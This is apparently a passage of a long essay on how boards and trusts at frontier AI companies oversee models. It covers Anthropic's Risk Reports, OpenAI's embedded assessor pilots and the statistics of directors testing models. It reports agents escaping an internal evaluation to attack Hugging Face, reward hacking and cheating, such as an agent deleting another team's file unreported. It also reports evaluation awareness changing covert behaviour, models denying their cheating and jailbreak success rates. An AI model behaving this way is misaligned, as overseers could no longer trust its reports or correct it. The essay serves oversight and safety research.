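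The main document Anthropic's overseers receive is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. It covers every released model and any internal model that the company thinks poses much greater risks of sabotage or of speeding up AI research than earlier models did. The company's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and "promptly" send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the colleagues' feedback.

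The feedback may be the most useful of the three, because directors can see from it where the company's own experts disagreed with the report. Anthropic's directors should get it without asking, whereas Helen Toner had to request the paperwork on GPT-4's features.

Anthropic's directors receive Risk Reports after the decision, so a director who found a flaw in one would have to persuade two executives to reverse something they had already approved. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), by contrast, appears to review major models before release.

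Risk Reports also follow the calendar rather than model releases, so if Anthropic launched a model a week after one report, the next might be almost six months away. The policy partly fixes this by requiring Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier than any it has publicly analysed. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to send these analyses to directors in advance, so under the policy a director could first read one when the public does.

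The trust should hear earlier, because Anthropic has promised to brief it regularly on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy contains no similar promise to the directors, though they may get the same information at ordinary board meetings.

Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The policy promises the board, but not the trust, a quarterly update on these reports. The update includes reports that management could not substantiate, so a manager cannot keep a complaint from the board by finding it baseless. If a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be among those who receive it. The company must also promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

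All of this is level 1 (reports) of the five levels of access. The quarterly updates might mention how a model behaved, but they mainly cover whether people followed the rules, so they fall short of level 5 (records of how models behave inside the company). Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work, have AI search them for security threats and other worrying behaviour, and include notable findings in the Risk Reports. The policy does not give overseers the logs themselves.

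### A vote in one kind of case

Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. For example, if Anthropic found that a new model could help a small team make a biological weapon, but argued that a competitor's generally available model was just as helpful, its executives could not approve the report alone.

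Requiring a vote here is sensible, since a company in a race can use the argument to excuse almost anything. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role". It does give the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of interpreting the policy. The officer, who is one of the two people who would otherwise make the final decision, may therefore decide whether a vote is required.

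Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque and reported that it could stop company decisions. The safety policy supports the claim about stopping decisions only for reports that depend on marginal risk. The trust may have other powers under its founding agreement or a separate voting agreement, neither of which was public when loops looked for them in October. The charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then try to stop the transfer through the directors it had chosen.

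The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, a power it gained on April 29, 2026, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and no financial interest in the company. They receive the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and have 30 days to comment.

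For trustees who aren't engineers, this may be more useful than a login. But the reviewers also get a report, and the policy mentions answers to their follow-up questions but not access to the model. If the company's testers had failed to draw out what a model could do, as most of GPT-4's red team did in 2022, a reviewer might suspect it but couldn't check. Anthropic's separate commitment to embedded evaluators, which Mowshowitz mentions, could help.

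### The founders' share

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. New investors got little control. A single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose.

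This limits the founders as well as the investors. If the trust's four directors voted to give themselves access to every checkpoint, the three directors elected by the founders' share could not outvote them, and the founders alone could not remove the four. The trust could also replace any of the four who refused to ask for access. A determined trust would therefore not need a written right to use the models.

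On Mowshowitz's reading of the October version of the filing, though, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The company created Class E shares, which give employees a vote on certain limited matters. If that vote extends to overruling the trust, trustees in a dispute with the founders would need to show employees their evidence, which OpenAI's directors could not do in 2023.

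The safety policy is also easier to change than the share structure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A change could therefore end the trustees' briefings over their objections, unless the directors they had appointed voted to keep the briefings.

### Whether Anthropic's overseers have used these rights

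A voluntary policy gives Anthropic's board and trust a right to information, but not a right to use models. Directors, unlike trustees, can also inspect records under section 220(d).

Anthropic's directors and trustees may still use its models. Anyone can buy access to the released ones, and the company could give directors early logins without publishing a rule about it. Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company and can presumably try whatever they like. It isn't known whether Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan or any trustee has tested a model before its release.

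The trust has chosen directors, which is some evidence that it uses its power over appointments. There is less evidence about the information it receives. Anthropic published a Risk Report before the July policy took effect, and if it followed its own procedure, the board and the trust received the report. The policy doesn't record whether either body has ever had to approve a report or has sent one back, or whether the trust has asked for an outside review.

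### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet's directors are its highest overseers. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. A "corporate governance function" must accept the argument before general release. Some large internal deployments get the same kind of review, which puts Google ahead of companies that closely review only releases.

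An earlier version of the framework, from February 2025, named examples of bodies that review the company's plans, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. These are internal panels, closer to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than to the SSC. The framework does not appear to give Alphabet's board a vote on releases or guarantee that the board will receive the safety case.

Alphabet's board has long assigned oversight of major risks to a committee. In 2024 a shareholder proposed adding AI to that committee's charter, and the proposal failed after the board opposed it. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance to settle an antitrust lawsuit by stockholders. The settlement has little to do with models, but the new committee would be a natural place for directors to receive safety cases if they want them.

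Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on Alphabet's board and hold just over half of the company's shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If an independent director asked to try unreleased versions of Gemini, the board could agree, but it could not keep allowing this for long if Page and Brin both opposed it.

### Meta

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as published in February 2025, leaves release decisions to "a leadership team". The team reads an assessment of the remaining risk and then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. The framework does not appear to mention the board of directors or explain who sits on the leadership team.

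Meta's board has an Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, which receives management's reports on the company's main risks. Those reports may well cover frontier models, but Meta has not published a rule requiring this, and it has not announced any right for directors to test a model. Until recently this mattered less than at other companies, because Meta released the weights (the files needed to run a model) for many of its models. Anyone, including a director, could study those models without Meta's permission, but a director needs that permission to study an unreleased model.

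Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls about three-fifths of the votes. At the next annual meeting, he could vote out any directors who demanded access against his wishes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's new shares with Meta's, but Meta has no trust to appoint directors whom Zuckerberg could not remove.

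### xAI

Elon Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. The directors with the most authority over Grok, xAI's model, therefore also oversee rockets and satellites. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so the Delaware cases on Blue Bell and Boeing do not bind it. Like Delaware, Texas lets directors inspect a company's books and records.

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI set numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI also assigned "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers, but the framework does not appear to name a board committee or give directors a part in approving a release.

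A director could easily check whether xAI had kept its rule by asking for two percentages. Those figures would not show her whether the rule was a good one, and a model that lies 49% of the time on MASK would meet it. After an hour of questioning the model herself, she might want a stricter limit.

Musk controls SpaceX's votes, so a director would struggle to impose a stricter limit, or even regular access, without his agreement.

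### The companies compared

There appears to be no public evidence that an outside director at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has tested a frontier model before release or asked to. This lack of public evidence is only weak evidence about what happens in private, as Reid Hoffman's early use of GPT-4 showed. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little. She was talking about OpenAI, which has disclosed more about its board than these three companies have about their oversight of models.

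The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks in the table date from 2025, and companies often revise such documents. "None stated" means that the document doesn't specify a role or access for the board, though the board may still have them.

| Company | Body | Power over releases | Highest documented level of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board of directors | Must approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role | 1 (reports) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 |
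| Anthropic | LTBT | Same approval; also elects four of seven directors | 1 (reports and briefings) | The same policy; Stokel-Walker |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board | None stated | None stated | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
| Meta | Board of directors | None stated | None stated | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 |
| xAI | SpaceX's board | None stated | None stated | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
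| OpenAI | SSC | Can halt a release | 1 in practice; the nonprofit has a good written claim to 3 (the version about to be released) | California's memorandum with OpenAI, October 2025 |

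## Outside assessors inside OpenAI, November 2026

Some outside researchers now have deeper documented access to unreleased frontier models than any independent director of the companies that build them. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would serve as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer under agreed terms. Depending on their task, they can study checkpoints and monitoring records, which are levels 4 and 5 of the five levels of access. But OpenAI chose the assessors and decides what they may see, and within three weeks it was arguing publicly with Apollo about how much access Apollo had.

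### The September pledges

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. That is much less than Altman had promised, because a company could keep such a pledge by hiring an evaluator and showing it very little.

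OpenAI published more detailed plans on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases for every stage from training to public release. They would check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had followed the conditions in each safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also try to get past the models' safeguards. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. OpenAI had therefore planned limits on publication well before it announced the pilots.

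Anthropic moved faster, and by mid-October six METR employees were working in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

METR published its first results from this arrangement on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. The review gave Anthropic's directors a second opinion from people who had read the private version of the Risk Report and seen much of the data behind it.

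### Apollo's case against testing only the final version

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late.

Some of the worst dangers can arise while a company is using a model internally. A model that did not share its developers' aims might start running unsupervised on the company's systems or corrupt its successor's training. An outsider who receives the release candidate months later may find nothing wrong with it, or find the problem only after the harm is done.

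Much also depends on the company's procedures. A tester with a login cannot tell whether the monitoring software covers every place where staff use the model, or what managers do when the software raises an alert. Apollo's remaining concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a test can be hard to distinguish from one that always behaves well. Records of ordinary internal use can help, since the model had less reason to suspect a test.

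Apollo's main example, the Hugging Face attack, is a good one. The agents escaped during an internal evaluation, so no test of a finished model could have caught them in time. Apollo and OpenAI's earlier research also supports the argument. They found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to reward over what users ask for. Someone with access to only the last checkpoint might notice this tendency but could not see it growing.

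Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator. Its description of past practice also does not fully fit OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company had given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, some testers also got versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's raw chain of thought. But this was pre-launch testing, and OpenAI did not mention giving anyone its monitoring records or incident logs. Those testers could have answered some of Apollo's concerns about the model, but few of its concerns about the company.

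The case for earlier access is a case for adding to tests of the final version, not for dropping them.

### What the four assessors may see

The four pilots differ a great deal in size and purpose.

| Assessor | Team and duration | Subject | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports, subject to redaction |
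| Goodfire | Unclear | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Unclear | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Unclear |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site from early December; team size not stated | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | One public report, subject to redaction, covering only released models |

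Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. One report will cover the claim about training, and a second will cover the other three.

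For the training stage, OpenAI said it would give Apollo selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and evaluation results. Apollo would also get records of changes during training and of behaviour that the monitoring systems had flagged, along with computing power and conversations with researchers. As described, this is far more access than any outside director of a frontier developer is known to have had.

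METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints and study both the monitoring records and records of the model's behaviour during training and testing. It sets its own priorities within that run and can change direction as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a later assessment of the company's monitoring.

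Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's initial training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on November 13, its staff can use "a handful" of models, including at least one that is for internal use only, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.

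This work could also help a board. If Transluce found that a test for deception missed obvious cases, a director would know to give less weight to every report that relied on the test.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces answers. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. Directors might benefit indirectly if the work makes models safer, but they should not count it as an independent check.

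### The rules for working inside the company

OpenAI published protocols on scoping, on-site security, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors have described how several of them work.

OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs, so assessors cannot browse freely. Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. This makes it harder to investigate unexpected findings. An employee who noticed something odd in a transcript might open the source code that afternoon, whereas an assessor might first have to explain why the code was relevant. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

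Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices and on its devices, though they can run some of their own tests and software on the models. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If outsiders can use an internal-only model under these conditions, management would find it hard to argue that the same model is too secret for a director to try.

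The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI approves a list of people Apollo may speak with. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

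A confirmation rule can stop an assessor from publishing gossip as fact. The requirement to tell the company about unplanned conversations is more worrying, especially a month after the three dismissed safety researchers warned that their former colleagues were afraid to speak up. An employee with bad news about a manager may well keep quiet if the company will learn that they approached an assessor.

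OpenAI's protocols for conflicts of interest include disclosures and "cool off periods", which normally require someone to wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors and said that no payment ever depended on the results. Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still unusual for an assessor to work for a possible buyer.

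### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

The publication terms are better than they were a year earlier. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Apollo says the new terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They also let Apollo tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

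Some of the earlier secrecy about unreleased models remains. Transluce is allowed to test an internal-only model but not to publish results about it. The public could learn that a released model had passed a flawed test without learning that a stronger internal model had exploited the flaw.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, as far as possible without revealing its contents.

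That list helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but it doesn't let them check METR's reasoning. Checking is especially important here because much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. A board that receives the full report can check the reasoning if it has someone who understands the evidence.

### The gap between the pledge and the pilots

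Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she said. An assessor without it can miss doubts that nobody puts in a formal document, like those in the Slack screenshots that OpenAI's directors saw in 2023.

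OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

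Those replies defend the pilots as a beginning, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce said its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo called its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners. He also noted that the company presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which he feared it was abandoning.

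In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

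Chen's word "initial" leaves room for more access later, and Apollo had always planned to begin with training. But OpenAI had promised access to more than one model even for that stage. With access to only part of one model's training, Apollo could also learn almost nothing about whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale concluded that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo set out to test. Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

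Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has broken its agreement or Apollo expected more than the agreement provided. But the dispute shows how much an assessment depends on who interprets its scope once the assessors have arrived.

### Whom the assessors answer to

The assessors have several audiences. Apollo and Transluce will publish reports after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

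The SSC should therefore learn things that Transluce cannot tell the public, apparently including results about internal-only models. The committee will still be relying on reports (level 1), but OpenAI's management will not have written this one. It is less clear whether the SSC will receive unredacted findings from Apollo, METR and Goodfire.

Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. It has to raise them with its contact at OpenAI first, and can then take them to executives and the SSC. If that fails, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. Nathan Labenz had no such route when he took his worries about GPT-4 to a director in 2022. If Apollo has terms like Transluce's, it could ask the SSC to settle the December dispute, but neither side appears to have said publicly whether the committee is involved.

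The findings will matter most if they arrive before a decision. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on decisions about frontier models. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 System Card on November 17, the day after it announced the pilots. Transluce had not started work yet, so its findings could not have informed the committee's view of that release.

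Transluce's announcement doesn't mention whether the SSC can commission an assessment, and there appears to be no public example of the committee choosing an assessor or setting a question for one. It probably has the power to do so, because it can halt a release and could presumably refuse to approve one until an assessor it trusted had examined the model. The nonprofit could also argue that it reasonably needs to share its access to models with an expert of its choice, though the 2025 memorandum doesn't say so explicitly.

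Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a clearer right to call in outsiders, but only to review a Risk Report. METR has much deeper access at Anthropic, but the company announced that arrangement as its own. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given an oversight body a written right to choose an assessor and grant it this kind of access.

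## What a director can and cannot learn by testing a model

Outside specialists now spend weeks or months inside OpenAI and Anthropic, so a director might reasonably ask why she should also spend an afternoon typing prompts into a model herself. The case for doing so has four steps:

1. A board has to judge what management tells it about a model.
2. The people whose work the board is judging decide what goes into the reports.
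3. Anyone who uses the model learns some things that the reports leave out.
4. Directors should therefore be able to use it.

### How well the argument holds up

Boards have to judge management's claims, although Delaware law doesn't require directors to check each one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, can't sensibly decide whether to halt a release without a view on whether the safety assessment is right. But many of the claims that matter aren't about the model. Helen Toner wanted to know whether a panel had approved three features of GPT-4, and she couldn't have learned that by prompting the model.

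What directors learn depends on who chooses the evidence they see. At Blue Bell, nobody sent the outside directors the detailed minutes of production meetings. At OpenAI in 2022, a director heard Nathan Labenz's worries about GPT-4 and then asked the team Labenz had criticised. Directors can miss evidence even when staff are honest, because reports cover only the tests that staff thought to run.

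Directors do have some evidence that management didn't write, such as METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report. They can also read public results. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes models' results on 17 safety benchmarks. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, co-founded Gray Swan, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked best in its test of how often agents cheat. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to developers. Nothing suggests that it favoured OpenAI, but OpenAI's other directors would be wise to want a second source.

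The case for giving directors access depends mostly on the claim that using a model reveals something new. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors of AI systems need at least "black-box" access, meaning they can question a system without seeing its inner workings, mainly because they can then be certain the answers came from the system. Other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. A report records what its author thinks a model does, whereas a transcript in which the model explains how to commit fraud shows a director that it doesn't always refuse such requests.

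*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is much more critical of such tests. A model can receive so many different inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. Their guesses bias the results, and they can easily miss unusual failures. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur also accept that questioning a system reveals nothing about its developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring during the Hugging Face attack, for example, was a failure of practice that questioning the model would not have revealed.

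The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the other three steps. Someone should use the model on the board's behalf, but it needn't be a director. But if a director sends someone else, she gets another report and has to decide how far to trust it. Spending an afternoon testing the model herself is a small commitment and gives her something to compare later reports with. This is a good reason for directors to do some of the testing, but not most of it.

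### How many runs it takes

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A director who watches n runs therefore has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. Faisal describes one agent that, when told to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The chance of catching a model cheating varies widely across Gray Swan's published rates.

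| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Chance in 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 33% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 88% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | 98% | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 4 |

In fifty runs, a director would probably catch Fable cheating but would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no cheating by Astra. If a company gave Astra 10,000 similar tasks, Astra would cheat in about 80.

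A director can learn little from a short series of clean runs. If a model misbehaved in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A director who sees 300 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives roughly the same upper limit. After 50 clean runs, she can say only that the rate is below about 6%, which doesn't rule out a model that cheats as often as Fable. At ten minutes each, 300 runs would take 50 hours, and she would still have a 97% chance of missing something that happens once in 10,000 runs.

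A low failure rate is also less reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure. Gray Swan's attacks got past Astra's safeguards against biological misuse in 2.9% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made fifty independent attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, so that no run affects another. This is roughly true if the director starts a fresh session each time, but not if agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A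 director who tests one agent at a time could therefore judge that agent correctly but badly underestimate how often agents cheat when her company runs hundreds of them together.

The formula also assumes that her tasks resemble the ones behind the published rate. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that models were "quite sensitive" to simple changes in a prompt, which makes tests of cheating noisy and easy to game. An average can also hide differences between tasks. A model that cheated every time in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. A director who picked one scenario and ran it 50 times would most likely see no cheating, but she would be certain to see it if she ran all 25 scenarios twice. She should therefore spread her runs over many kinds of task.

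Gray Swan's rates are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, the same as Fable, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that interval, the chance of seeing Opus cheat at least once in 50 runs ranges from 45% to 98%.

She also has to recognise cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It warned that a model can seem to solve a hard task by exploiting a flaw in the test. Asking the model doesn't help much. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, models in the study failed to acknowledge their cheating, and fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. If a director noticed only half of Fable's cheats, her chance of catching at least one in 50 runs would fall from 88% to about 65%. To do better, she or a helper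 would have to read the log of what the agent did as well as its final answer.

### Skill and anecdotes

Most directors lack skill at elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. According to Labenz, so did most of GPT-4's red team. The skill seems fairly rare, judging by a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, in which only about a quarter of the people who tried to get past models' safeguards succeeded (1,179 of 4,508). Some of the others may have barely tried, but they had all chosen to enter, and Gray Swan has paid out over $1 million in prizes across its contests.

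Skill at prompting one model doesn't fully carry over to the next, so a director who learned on last year's model may need to start again. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. Questions that drew out this ability well in one model could produce results little better than chance in another.

A director's lack of skill matters much more when her test fails to find a problem than when it finds one. If a beginner gets a model to ignore its safeguards in ten minutes, the safeguards are weak, but if she gets nowhere, she has learned very little. If the model gives her instructions for making a toxin, it has failed to refuse, but the instructions may be wrong, and she probably can't tell.

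People remember a vivid failure far better than a table of results, and one bad conversation could turn a director against a model that is safer than its competitors. Suppose she watches ten runs and sees the model cheat in one. Her best guess at the rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the model could cheat nearly as rarely as Astra or more often than most of its rivals. She should ask the safety team to run the same prompt several hundred times and give her the count.

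The same caution applies to good impressions. A demonstration at a board meeting is also an anecdote, and management chose it, so a director has at least as much reason to distrust it as her own afternoon of testing the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, affects tests run by specialists as well as beginners. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each company's line of closed models, the newest did best. All 12 models have since had successors, so the ones a director would test today may well be better at this.

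A director needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the evidence is mixed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of a model called o3. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate at which o3 acted covertly against instructions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

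*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed evidence on whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem found that changing this awareness shifted behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Knecht and colleagues edited the reasoning of openly available models, much as Apollo had done with o3, and found little or no effect on their answers. A model that recognises a test is not necessarily hiding something, but OpenAI accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

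Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps a director detect whether the model is aware of being tested. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found signs of this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning 0.8% of the time, but in its internal workings 6.5% of the time. A director using a chat window can't see those internal workings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", which includes a director's afternoon of testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned too often that it might be in a test.

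A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters more for some questions than for others. If a director asks whether a model can draft a contract and it drafts a good one, she has her answer even if the model suspected a test. The suspicion matters much more if she wants to know whether an agent would hide a mistake when nobody is watching. A few sessions without problems can't settle that, and she shouldn't tell the board that they have.

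A director's own work may look more natural to a model than a benchmark does. Li and colleagues asked models to consider several cues, including an informal tone and follow-up questions that react to the last answer, both of which suggest real use. A director who brings a real problem and argues about it would supply plenty of both. But another cue was whether the person asking already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. Labenz's best technique was to replay consultations whose outcome he knew, so a director who copies him should avoid hinting at the answer.

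### Meddling, leaks and lost time

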